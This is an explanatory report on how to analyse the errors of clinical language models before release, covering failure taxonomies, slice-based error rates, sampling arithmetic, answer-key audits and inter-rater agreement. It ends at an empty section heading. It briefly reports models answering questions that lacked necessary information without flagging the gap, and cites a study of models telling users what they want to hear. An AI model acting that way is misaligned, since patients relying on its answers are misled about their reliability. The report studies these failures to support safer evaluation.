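# Error analysis of clinical language models before deployment

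## What error analysis is and why one accuracy score is not enough

Error analysis is the structured study of a model's mistakes. Reviewers collect the wrong outputs, sort them by type, grade the harm each could do, and look for the conditions in which they recur. Engineers have long done this to improve their software. *MedError* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes how error analysis identifies what needs fixing during training, documents a model's limits during testing, and helps explain a drop in performance when a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere. Another reason to analyze the errors of a model that will give medical advice is to decide whether to release it at all.

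In this report, a clinical language model is any language model that people use on medical text or medical questions, whether a general chatbot or a specialised product.

### What counts as an error depends on the use

In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 medical tasks for language models, from writing notes to assigning billing codes. The nine models they tested in early 2025 scored between 0.74 and 0.85 (out of 1) on writing clinical notes, and between 0.53 and 0.63 on administrative tasks. Accuracy therefore depends on the kind of task, which one overall score would hide even before anyone examines individual mistakes.

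A model that summarises a record or turns a consultation into a note errs when it writes something the source does not support (a hallucination) or leaves out something the next reader needs, such as a penicillin allergy (an omission). According to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, omissions may be harder to catch than hallucinations because the clinician has to notice that something is missing.

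Other models draft replies to messages patients send through a hospital's secure portal, for a clinician to edit and send. A medically accurate reply can still be a bad one. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 portal messages in which AI drafts often ran too long and skipped the follow-up questions a doctor would have asked. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a list of 59 error codes for such drafts, covering tone, privacy and clinic workflow as well as clinical reasoning. Their physician found at least one error in 57 of 100 drafts from late 2024 and early 2025. The team had deliberately chosen half of those drafts from ones an automated checker had flagged, so the figure does not show how common errors are among all drafts.

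Clinician review does not reliably catch errors in AI drafts. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates' summary, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

A model that advises clinicians can err by commission, recommending something inappropriate, or by omission, failing to recommend something the case required. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of error in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*. Their model recommended restarting four heart drugs in a frail 80-year-old woman who had stopped them nine months before. It also missed that several other patients were taking methotrexate without the folic acid that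 should go with it.

Patients also ask models questions directly. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to an OpenAI figure that the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026). OpenAI has begun letting American users connect their medical records (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) lists diagnosing themselves and understanding lab results among people's reasons. In this patient-facing use, the patient or a carer reads the answer and acts on it without a clinician checking it first.

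Risk also varies within this group. A patient who asks *"What should I do if my child has a fever?"* wants advice, while one who asks whether adults can catch a child's illness wants knowledge. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) concentrates on questions that seek advice, because acting on a bad answer to those can do the most harm. An answer can also go wrong by assuming something the patient never said. For example, a maternal health assistant tested in *MATRI* (2026) gave reassurance that held only for a particular stage of pregnancy, although the question did not mention the stage.

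### The basic terms

The Normand study has real examples of most of the vocabulary. The team tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, on the coded records of 277 English patients. The model had to find prescribing problems and propose what to do about them, and an expert clinician marked its answers in October and November 2025.

One patient, a woman of 56, took the blood-pressure drug ramipril as a 2.5 mg tablet plus a 1.25 mg tablet. No single tablet contains 3.75 mg, so her doctor had prescribed the pair on purpose. The model took it for a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller tablet. The *failure mode* is what anyone can observe in the output: the model treats a deliberate combination as a mistake. The *failure cause* is the explanation on offer, in this case that the model did not know how British doctors make up a dose. Causes are hypotheses,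 and an analyst can be wrong about them while being quite right about the mode. (Normand and colleagues say "failure reason" for cause.)

A *systematic error* recurs under conditions that someone can describe. For three patients, the model got the contents of Monomil XL, a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, wrong. It implied once that the mediction contained clopidogrel, once that it was a calcium channel blocker and once that it was an opioid. Although the wrong answers differed, the error is systematic because it recurred in records that mention Monomil XL. By contrast, a misread date in one record would be an isolated error.

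A *slice* is a describable subset of cases whose error rate one can measure separately. For example, patients on 15 or more medicines are a slice. The model's average score for them was 0.65 out of 1, compared with 0.83 for patients on four or fewer.

A *taxonomy* is a set of defined categories for labelling failures. Normand and colleagues sorted 178 failures into five:

| Category | Failures |
|---|---|
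| Acting with too much confidence on uncertain information | 51 |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 |
| Getting a fact wrong | 25 |
| Right goal, unsafe route to it | 23 |

Sorting the errors shows that only 14% are factual, so a better drug database would have addressed about one failure in seven.

*Severity* is how bad the harm would be if someone followed the erroneous output. Misjudging the risk of a skin cream counts as one error, and so does telling a patient to immediately stop taking verapamil that they need to control their heart rate. The clinician rated only the verapamil advice, out of the 178, as potentially severe.

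### How an average conceals a pattern

Suppose a model answers 1,000 patient messages and gets 50 of them wrong. Its error rate is 5% and its accuracy is 95%. If 40 of the messages came from pregnant patients and the model got 20 of those wrong, its error rate is 50% for pregnant patients (20/40) and about 3% for everyone else (30/960).

The overall rate is just the average of the rates in the slices, weighted by their size. If $w_g$ is the share of messages in slice $g$ and $e_g$ the error rate there, then

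$$e = \sum_g w_g e_g = 0.04 \times 0.50 + 0.96 \times 0.03125 = 0.05$$

Pregnant patients carry a weight of only 0.04, so the model could get every one of their messages wrong and still score 93%. The 5% error rate also depends on the mix of messages. In an antenatal clinic, where perhaps 80% of messages come from pregnant patients, the same model would answer about 41% of all messages wrongly.

If errors fell evenly, forty messages would contain about two, so twenty is far more than chance would produce. But nobody sees the cluster unless someone recorded pregnancy or thought to look for it.

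*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that looked for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The model's overall AUC was 0.87. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes by eye and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Four in five of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, so the overall score mostly measured performance on patients who had already been treated. The model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may be at risk. The problem persists in imaging.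 *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the patient data that developers have available.

A score can also mislead by measuring something easier than the job. Normand and colleagues first checked whether their model flagged the patients who had any prescribing problem and did not flag the others, which it managed for 265 of 277 patients (95.7%). They then checked whether it had found all the right problems and proposed the right remedy, or had correctly found nothing to do, which it managed for 130 patients (46.9%). Even the lower score may be too high, because the clinician marked the answers with the model's output on the screen, which tends to bias markers towards agreement.

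### Error analysis before large language models

Much of the earlier work on clinical text was concept extraction, in which a program searches a doctor's notes for items on a fixed list, such as a fall, a drug or a symptom. Scoring the results is fairly simple because each item is either in the note or not. *Precision* ($P$) is the share of the items the program reports that are correct, *recall* ($R$) is the share of the items present that it reports, and the F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$.

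Researchers were classifying errors by cause well before chatbots. *Evaluation of natural language processing from emergency department computerized medical records*, from 2011, reported a recall of 85.8% on 1,952 concepts and broke down the 278 misses by cause. But teams mostly made up their own categories, which made it hard to compare errors across hospitals.

*A Taxonomy for Advancing Systematic Error Analysis* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of two Mayo Clinic programs, one that found signs of delirium and one that found falls, on records from two other health systems. The falls program's F1 was 0.97 at Mayo, but 0.82 at one new site and 0.21 at the other, where only 12% of the falls it flagged counted as correct. The delirium program's F1 fell from 0.96 at Mayo to 0.50 and 0.60 at the new sites. Two reviewers then examined all 2,804 errors. Their work led to a taxonomy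 that, after trials at three universities, has 43 classes of error.

The most common class of error, with 1,634 cases (58% of the total), came from the human annotators. They had missed something in the text, so a program that correctly found it was marked wrong. Negation came next with 608 cases (22%), as when a program takes "no confusion" for confusion. A team that saw the F1 of 0.21 and went straight to retraining would have misdirected much of its effort. Sorting the errors was also difficult. In the early rounds, the two reviewers, both with more than eight years' experience, agreed only moderately well on the labels, with F1 agreement of 0.71 and then 0.75.

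Fu and colleagues also checked their error classes against 30 newer studies. They set aside nine classes that came from text-generating language models, because those classes graded the harm in what a model had written and were unrelated to extraction. Excluding them was sensible for their purpose, but most of today's clinical models generate text.

### Why free text is harder to mark

A question in free text usually has more than one acceptable answer. In *MedUPS*, Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026) cut published case reports off at decision points, asked models for the next step, and had a judge model (a language model that marks another's output) compare each reply with what the report recorded next. The judge marked their best model wrong on about a third of 500 decisions. In one of these, the model suggested an MRI scan for a painless lump by the knee, while the doctors started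 with an X-ray and ultrasound and did the MRI later. A language model then sorted all the failures and classed only 2.0% of the decisions as clinically wrong. That is a lower bound, because the model was instructed to give the benefit of the doubt and no clinician checked its sorting. Swapping the judge for a different model also cut the measured accuracy from 67% to 58% on identical answers, so the score can't justify a release unless someone also reads the failures.

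Missing content is hard to mark because the answer contains no wrong text to point to. A marker needs a list of what a good answer should contain, and someone has to write that list for every case. The effort is worthwhile because strong models now seem to do worse on omissions than on factual errors. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), every model had its lowest error rate on factual accuracy and did far worse on completeness.

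Models that write free text can also invent plausible claims. An extraction program could misread a note, but it could not make up a sentence about a drug's contents and reason coherently from it, as happened with Monomil XL. Invention may be becoming less common in some settings. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports annotations of 1,008 pieces of model reasoning, which rarely contained made-up information. More often, the model had stopped looking for information too early. The share of reasoning with errors ranged from 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B, so error rates should always be quoted with the model's name.

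### The steps in order

Liu and colleagues divide the work into planning, analysis, interpretation and reporting. For a model that may reach patients it helps to cut it finer. With the 1,000 messages as the example:

1. Choose the cases. The team gathers messages like those the model will meet, with enough from small, high-risk groups to measure them separately, and checks that the answer key is right.
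2. Mark them. Clinicians, or a judge model that clinicians have checked, compare each answer with the key under written rules about what counts as an error.
3. Sort the failures. Reviewers read the 50 wrong answers, name the failure modes and count them by slice. This is the point at which the 20 errors among 40 pregnant patients come to light.
4. Grade the harm. Giving the wrong clinic hours is an error, and so is telling a woman with a severe headache late in pregnancy to rest and see how she feels. A harm scale keeps them apart.
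5. Probe for more. Twenty errors suggest a weakness without showing its extent, so the team writes new cases around it, for instance by sending the same message with and without the pregnancy. The CheckList method of behavioural testing works along these lines.
6. Decide on release. The team can fix the model, keep it away from certain questions, put a clinician back in between, or hold it back. If they change the model, they have a new model, and the old error rates no longer describe it.

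## Choosing the cases and checking the answer key

An error rate describes only the cases a team tested, marked against the answers the team believed to be right. If none of the cases involve pregnant patients, the test will miss the model's errors about pregnancy. Where the answer key is wrong, correct answers will count as errors.

### Where the cases come from

Exam questions are the easiest cases to use because they come with an answer key. The best-known set, MedQA, has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with a short case and four options. A wrong answer can reveal that the model lacks a fact or reasons badly from a full set of findings. But the question writer has already picked out the findings that matter, so the test can't show whether the model would have asked for them. The options also give the model hints that it wouldn't get from a patient. *Benchmark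 Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and Wright, 2026) cites an experiment in which accuracy fell by 8% to 38% when researchers replaced the right option with "none of the above". A rigid answer format can also cause errors that the model would not make in its own words, which matters most in tests of how well it judges urgency.

Vignettes let a team test emergencies that turn up once in thousands of real messages. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, consists mostly of vignettes. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model wrote most of the HealthBench conversations from situations physicians had listed, and that 262 physicians wrote the marking criteria. But vignettes reveal failures only in situations somebody thought of, and invented patients tend to mention the symptom that matters.

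Real records contain details that a vignette writer would be unlikely to invent, such as Monomil XL, the brand name that led the model to make an error in Normand and colleagues' NHS study. They also contain out-of-date medication lists, contradictions and pages of irrelevant detail. However, they don't show how a model handles a patient's own account of the problem, and they record what clinicians did, which may not be what they should have done. Few teams use real records; Liu, Liu and Wright put the share of evaluations with real patient data at 5%.

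Questions logged by search engines, patient portals or chatbots are the closest match to what a patient-facing model will be asked. People leave out their age, misspell their drugs and assume things that aren't true, and testing on these questions will show where a model fails to cope. But logs usually don't record what was wrong with the patient, so clinicians have to write the answer key. Emergencies are also rare in logs, and a collection of the most common searches may contain none. For a patient-facing model, it makes sense to start with logged questions and add vignettes for the dangerous situations they lack.

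### Sampling, and weighting the results back

In a random sample, every case in the pool has the same chance of selection. This makes the error rate a fair estimate for the whole pool, but small groups barely appear. For a stratified sample, the team divides the pool into slices and draws at random within each one, so every slice is represented. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, drawing about half the questions for each of 55 medical calculators. A risk-enriched sample is a stratified sample that takes more than a proportional share of cases from the slices where errors are more likely or more harmful.

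Suppose 5% of a model's future users are high-risk patients. The team tests 100 high-risk cases and 100 ordinary ones, and the model fails 20 of the first and 2 of the second. Pooling them gives 22 failures in 200, or 11%. But half of the test cases were high-risk, while only one patient in twenty is. Weighting each slice's error rate by its share of the patients gives

$$e = 0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.010 + 0.019 = 0.029$$

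or 2.9%. Someone who quotes the 11% makes the model look almost four times as bad as it is. A report on the model needs the 2.9% and, because an average can hide a bad slice, the 20% as well.

A random sample of 200 would have contained about ten high-risk patients and two failures among them, which is too few to tell a 20% error rate from a 5% one. Enrichment is better for error analysis because it gives the reviewers twenty failures to read, although it raises the standard error of the overall figure slightly, from about 1.2 percentage points to 1.3.

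Weighting works only if the team draws cases at random within each slice and knows each slice's share of the population. If the team picks cases because they look hard, it can't use the result to estimate a population rate unless it also samples the cases it passed over.

### How many cases it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose a model gets through $n$ cases without one dangerous answer. If its true rate of dangerous answers is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

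$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, for samples of more than 30. After 300 clean cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or ten dangerous answers in every 1,000 messages. To lower the bound to one in 1,000, a team needs 3,000 clean cases.

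The same arithmetic applies within a slice, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for age and sex groups in drug trials. If only 15 of the 300 clean cases involve pregnant patients, the model could still be failing 18% of pregnant patients. (With so few cases the shortcut is too crude, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

Enriching the sample with high-risk patients makes it much easier to find failures concentrated among them. If a failure affects 2% of high-risk patients and nobody else, and high-risk patients make up 5% of the population, it occurs in one case in 1,000. A team sampling at random needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while a team sampling only high-risk patients needs about 150.

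All these bounds assume that the markers catch every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If markers miss half of the dangerous answers, 300 cases with no recorded failures are still consistent with a true rate as high as 2%.

### Repeated runs are not new cases

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so teams run each case several times. Ten runs of 30 cases yield 300 answers but still cover only 30 cases. Even if none of the 300 answers contains an error, the $n$ in the rule of three is 30, and the model could still get a tenth of future cases wrong every time.

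Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of chance involved. One is which questions happened to be in the test, with variance $\text{Var}(x)$. The other is the model's wavering on any given question, with average variance $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$. For $n$ questions with $K$ runs each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

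Extra runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's worked example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, four runs per question halve the variance, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises averaging the runs of each question and treating that average as a single observation.

Treating responses to the same prompt as independent can make a study look far more precise than it is. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of how readily Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, about 25 for each. The standard correction, which *GYROval* (2026) sets out for language model tests, divides the number of responses by $1 + \rho(m-1)$, where $m$ is the number of responses per prompt and $\rho$ measures how alike those responses are. With $\rho$ at 0.171, the 8,830 responses were equivalent to about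 1,716 independent ones, and the margins of error should have been 2.3 times as wide. Rewordings and translations of one vignette need the same correction.

Running each case several times is still useful. A patient usually asks once, and a model that gives a dangerous answer in one run out of ten will harm some of the people who ask. A team that runs each case only once will usually miss the dangerous answer.

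### The MedQA audit

In January 2025, Liu, Liu and Wright tested o1, then one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models, on the 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set. It missed 63, for an accuracy of 95%. Before analysing the model's reasoning, they looked up each of the 63 in the online question bank it came from. Fourteen had lost a figure needed to answer them. Another twelve were ambiguous, and the question banks had corrected them since MedQA's makers copied them in 2020. So 26 of the 63 apparent errors, or 41%, came from faults in the test.

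One of the twelve describes a three-month-old girl who coughs and struggles to breathe while feeding, and who has a heart murmur. The question asks what abnormality goes with the likely cause. The options include a deletion on chromosome 22, which is the key's answer, and the mother's drinking during pregnancy. The question bank later added that the girl has muscle spasms when someone takes her blood pressure, a classic sign of the chromosome disorder. MedQA still has the version without that sentence, so a model that chooses alcohol is marked wrong without having seen that clue.

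Missing figures can be hard to spot. One question about a woman with heartburn never mentions a scan, but the original included a chest CT showing the lung scarring that the diagnosis depends on.

Without the 26 flawed questions, o1's error rate drops from 4.9% to 3.0% (37 of 1,247). Even that rate is uncertain, because the audit covered only the questions o1 got wrong. The 1,210 it got right may well include other questions with missing figures, which o1 may have answered correctly by a lucky guess or because it had memorized them in training. Checking only the failures can lower the measured error rate but never reveals undeserved passes, so a team should also check a random sample of the passes.

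Neither o1 nor the smaller o3-mini pointed out a problem with any of the 26 questions. GPT-5.2-pro, a version from December 2025, pointed out problems with six, five with missing figures and one that was ambiguous. The models mostly answered anyway, which is arguably more worrying for a patient-facing model than the lost marks, because patients' messages often leave out something that the answer depends on.

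Other question sets have faults like MedQA's. A practising physician who read samples from four sets for Warner and colleagues found a MedQA case of chest pain that included the words "An ECG is shown" but no ECG, and a MedMCQA item that asks only what "Blockers" are for. Medical students who screened questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) also found plainly wrong answer keys.

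Keys that a language model helped to write can be worse. Each question in MedCalc-Bench requires calculating a medical score, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, from a patient note. To make the key, GPT-4 extracted the facts from each note and scripts did the arithmetic. Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro work out each answer five times without seeing the key, and generally accepted a result only if four runs agreed. They estimate that at least 27% of the 1,047 test answers are wrong or impossible to compute. One answer in the key includes a correction for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

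Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers. They matched the new key on 37 and the old one on 10. The old key is much more accurate overall than this suggests, since the team chose these 50 for the size of the disagreement. In February 2026, the team tested four frontier models, which scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher on the new key than on the old one. Some of that gain could be an artefact. A vote among five copies of Gemini won't catch a mistake they share, so a model that misreads a scoring rule the way Gemini does gets credit for it. But the physicians' answers suggest the new key is a real improvement.

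### When experts disagree on the answer

Some questions have no agreed answer for the key to match. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had clinicians answer 319 MedQA questions without seeing the key, and they agreed with it on only 51% to 59%. GPT-4 had failed most of these questions, so the figures don't describe MedQA as a whole. Still, on 97 questions, neither of two clinicians gave the key's answer. Some of these questions may just be hard, while on others the disagreement may reflect differences between British training and the American practice that the key assumes.

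Asking one more expert to check the answer key may not settle whether it is right. Two oncologists checked 50 answers from *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a safety test for models that advise on cancer treatment. One agreed with all 50 and the other with 34. A team that had hired only the first would have seen no disagreement with its key. Fifteen of the 16 disputes were about whether the case gave enough information or which treatment was best.

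Missing information causes disagreement elsewhere too. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 marking decisions. In a subset that physicians had sorted by type of uncertainty, the rate was 28.0% where the conversation lacked context or was unclear, 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Filling the gaps in a case might therefore reduce disagreement among experts, though perhaps not by much, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

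When testing patient-facing models, it is often better to leave an incomplete message unchanged and make asking for the missing information part of the right answer. For example, if a parent's message about a fever doesn't give the child's age, adding the age makes the case easier to mark, but the case no longer tests whether the model asks for it.

Where experts still disagree, the answer is usually decided by majority vote, but a close vote makes it hard to tell good performers from bad ones. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues explain in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) that if three doctors in five choose one of two answers, another doctor will match the majority about 60% of the time, and a coin will match it 50% of the time. They tested this on chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Where the five agreed, three other radiologists had an F1 of 0.98 in spotting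 devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 were more than 22 points behind. Where the five split three to two, the other radiologists fell to 0.72 and the models, at about 0.76, seemed slightly better. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement, and point out that an adjudicator who breaks a tie adds only one more opinion.

Another option is to drop disputed cases. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) removed any question that at least two experts called ambiguous, which eliminated three of 108. That is sensible for exam questions, but patients will still send ambiguous messages. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) favours scoring models against the whole spread of expert opinion. A simple version for free-text advice is to count an answer as a failure if every expert rejects it, and to list it separately if only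 some do. Someone should read the separate list before release, because one dissenting expert may have seen a danger that the others missed.

### When the record cannot supply an answer

Of the 887 MedCalc-Bench answers on which Gemini's runs agreed, 66 were "N/A" because the note lacked a fact the score requires or the score made no sense for that patient. Ye and colleagues suggest keeping such cases and making "N/A" the right answer. The cases would then test whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, which o1 failed to do on MedQA. The test also needs plenty of answerable cases, or a model could pass by always declining.

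When a record doesn't contain the answer, inferring it from what the record does contain can produce wrong labels. For example, patients can have the symptoms of a disease without having the disease. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a language model read records and labelled which patients had a given diagnosis. A reviewer then checked the 186 positive labels that rested on symptoms alone and overturned 118 of them.

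When the records don't contain an answer key, as in the NHS medication-review study, clinicians have to judge the cases themselves. It is better if they write down their answers before they see the model's, because in that study there was a risk that clinicians would be biased towards agreeing with the model. The physicians in Ye and colleagues' study saw neither the old key nor the new one, but only one physician answered each question, so nobody knows how often a second would have disagreed.

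## Reading the failures and sorting them into categories

Once a team has checked its answer key, someone has to read the outputs that really are wrong. The usual method, called coding, comes from social research. Readers attach short labels (codes) to what they see in each output and gradually build categories from them.

### Coding by hand

To review the 50 wrong answers to the 1,000 patient messages, the reader needs each patient's message, the facts of the case, the answer key and the model's answer side by side, because advice that looks sensible by itself can be dangerous for a particular patient. The reader then writes a free-text note in plain words on what was wrong with the answer, such as "35 weeks pregnant, severe headache, told to rest and see how she feels". Guesses at the cause, such as "doesn't know about pre-eclampsia", belong in a separate column.

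After ten or so notes, the reader groups the similar ones. Perhaps three answers told patients to wait when they needed care that day, and two got the urgency right but left out a warning sign. Each group then needs a name and a definition that a stranger could apply:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Name | Advises waiting when care is urgent |
| Definition | The answer recommends rest, home treatment or a routine appointment, and the key calls for care the same day |
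| Include | Answers that mention urgent care only as a fallback if things get worse |
| Exclude | Answers that get the urgency right but omit a warning sign (label these "missing safety advice") |
| Typical case | Severe headache at 35 weeks of pregnancy, told to rest |

The rules for what each category includes and excludes matter most, because readers mainly disagree about cases on the border between two categories. The team codes the next batch with these definitions. If a failure fits no category, the team adds a new one or changes an old one, and must then recode the earlier batches. The team stops when new batches no longer add categories.

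Liu, Liu and Wright worked this way on the 37 errors that were left after their MedQA audit. Two coders separately read the reasoning that o1 had written out for five wrong answers and noted what went wrong. They met, agreed on a written guideline, and repeated the process with five more until they had covered all 37. They ended up with four categories:

- Information synthesis errors (11), in which the model gave weight to the wrong findings. For a 76-year-old man with lung cancer, the reasoning dwelt on his asbestos exposure and neglected his weight loss, anaemia and heavy smoking.
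- Therapeutic decision errors (11), such as choosing the wrong first-line drug for a fungal infection.
- Diagnostic reasoning errors (9), such as failing to connect a baby's facial features with the syndrome that causes them.
- Foundational principle errors (6), which concern ethics and statistics.

Some of the categories are hard to tell apart. One type of diagnostic error is defined as starting treatment before finishing the diagnostic work. In one example, the model prioritized involving social services over an urgent CT scan for an infant with suspicious head injuries. But calling social services isn't treatment, so another coder following the definition might well have put the case in a different category. "Premature cognitive closure", which means settling too soon on a diagnosis or a plan, is classed here as a therapeutic error, although it could just as easily be a diagnostic one.

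In early 2025, the coders also applied their categories to three other models' answers to the same 37 questions. Information synthesis errors made up 11 of o1's 37 errors but only 3 of DeepSeek-R1's 23. These were the questions that o1 had got wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 may have made quite different mistakes on the other 1,210, so the comparison doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 is better at weighing evidence.

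Liu, Liu and Wright stopped because they ran out of errors, so they may have missed some kinds of failure. A kind that makes up 3% of a model's errors, for example, has about a one-in-three chance of being absent from a sample of 37 errors. An older study, *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes* (Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues, 2025), built a taxonomy from GPT-4's reasoning about cancer patients' notes, with an explicit rule to stop when 25 responses in a row had added no new code. It is better for such a rule to count failures than outputs. Only about 27% of GPT-4's responses to such notes contained an error, so 25 responses would have included about seven failures, which is weak evidence that the taxonomy was complete.

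The study's annotators marked the first wrong step in the reasoning and labeled a later error only if it did not follow from that step. Without a rule like this, one early misreading can count as five errors. The rule is still useful, even though GPT-4 is long out of date and its error rates are now of historical interest.

### Using a ready-made taxonomy

Borrowing a taxonomy saves weeks of work and makes results easier to compare with other people's, but people reading the failures then tend to notice only the errors it lists.

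*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* took its error categories from Croskerry's account of how doctors misdiagnose. The models worked through 20 blood cancer cases in three rounds, requesting one piece of information at a time. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, checked 1,008 pieces of reasoning from 17 models that revealed their reasoning in full, and found errors in 89 (8.8%). One of the researchers reviewed a random 50 of its assessments. The most common errors were search satisficing (ending the search after one plausible explanation), premature closure (accepting a diagnosis before checking it properly) and anchoring (sticking to a first impression despite evidence against it).

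The taxonomy behind the 8.8% error rate excluded wrong diagnoses, missed findings and incomplete investigations because the team measured them in other ways. Across all 32 models in the study, only 41.6% of final-round diagnoses were fully correct. Much of the reasoning without an error label therefore probably led to a wrong or incomplete diagnosis.

Anchoring is rare or very common in this study, depending on the definition. There were only 93 labelled errors of all kinds. But the researchers also compared each model's diagnosis in the first round with its diagnosis in the last, and counted it as anchoring when neither was fully right. The first diagnosis was not fully right in 323 instances, and in 212 of these (66%) the last one wasn't either. Some of these may be anchoring, but a model can also stay wrong because it never asked for the decisive test or couldn't name the exact subtype.

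A borrowed taxonomy also carries assumptions about what the model is for. *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* (2026) defines eight error labels. One penalises everyday words, such as "tummy ache" instead of "abdominal pain" in a discharge summary, but "tummy ache" may be the better choice in a reply to a worried parent. Another classes any refusal to diagnose as a failure to answer, although refusing is sometimes right.

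The eight labels also overlap. The example of an "output error" is a model's claim that a normal resting heart rate is 10 to 20 beats per minute. That claim also fits the definition of a hallucination, a statement with no support in medical knowledge, so two careful readers could label it differently without either being wrong.

For a patient-facing model, it is probably best to categorize a batch or two of failures by hand before reading any published taxonomy. The team can then match its own categories to the published ones and keep any that have no counterpart.

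### Measuring agreement between readers

Suppose two clinicians label the same 100 outputs as harmful or harmless:

| | Second clinician: harmful | Second clinician: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **First clinician: harmful** | 10 | 5 |
| **First clinician: harmless** | 5 | 80 |

They agree on 90 outputs out of 100. But both call most outputs harmless, so they would often agree even if they handed out their labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

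$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Each clinician calls 15% of the outputs harmful and 85% harmless. By chance, both would say "harmful" for $0.15 \times 0.15$ of them and "harmless" for $0.85 \times 0.85$, which gives

$$p_e = 0.0225 + 0.7225 = 0.745, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} \approx 0.61$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers often call anything above 0.6 "substantial". Yet these clinicians agreed on only 10 of the 20 outputs that at least one of them called harmful.

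Kappa also depends on how common the category is. If the clinicians had agreed on 2 harmful outputs and 88 harmless ones, and split the other ten as before, they would still agree 90% of the time but kappa would be only 0.23. Harmful outputs are usually rare, so a team should publish the whole table along with the kappa.

Agreement on real medical failures can be about as good as in the first example. For *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), two clinical medicine students sorted 500 failed answers into three categories and reached a kappa of 0.61. The researchers deliberately included many borderline cases, so agreement on ordinary failures may be higher.

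An average kappa can hide a weak category, just as average accuracy can hide a weak slice. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) reports a separate kappa for each way a team of language models discussing a patient can fail. Two experts coded 330 cases, and their average kappa was 0.76. They reached 0.88 on whether a wrong consensus had suppressed a correct minority view, but only 0.65 on whether deference to authority had distorted the reasoning. This may be because a suppressed view is visible in the transcript, whereas a reader has to infer deference.

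Readers should calculate kappa from the labels they gave before any discussion. Liu, Liu and Wright settled differences by consensus and reported no kappa for their taxonomy, so we can't tell how well another pair of coders would reproduce it.

### The NHS medication reviews

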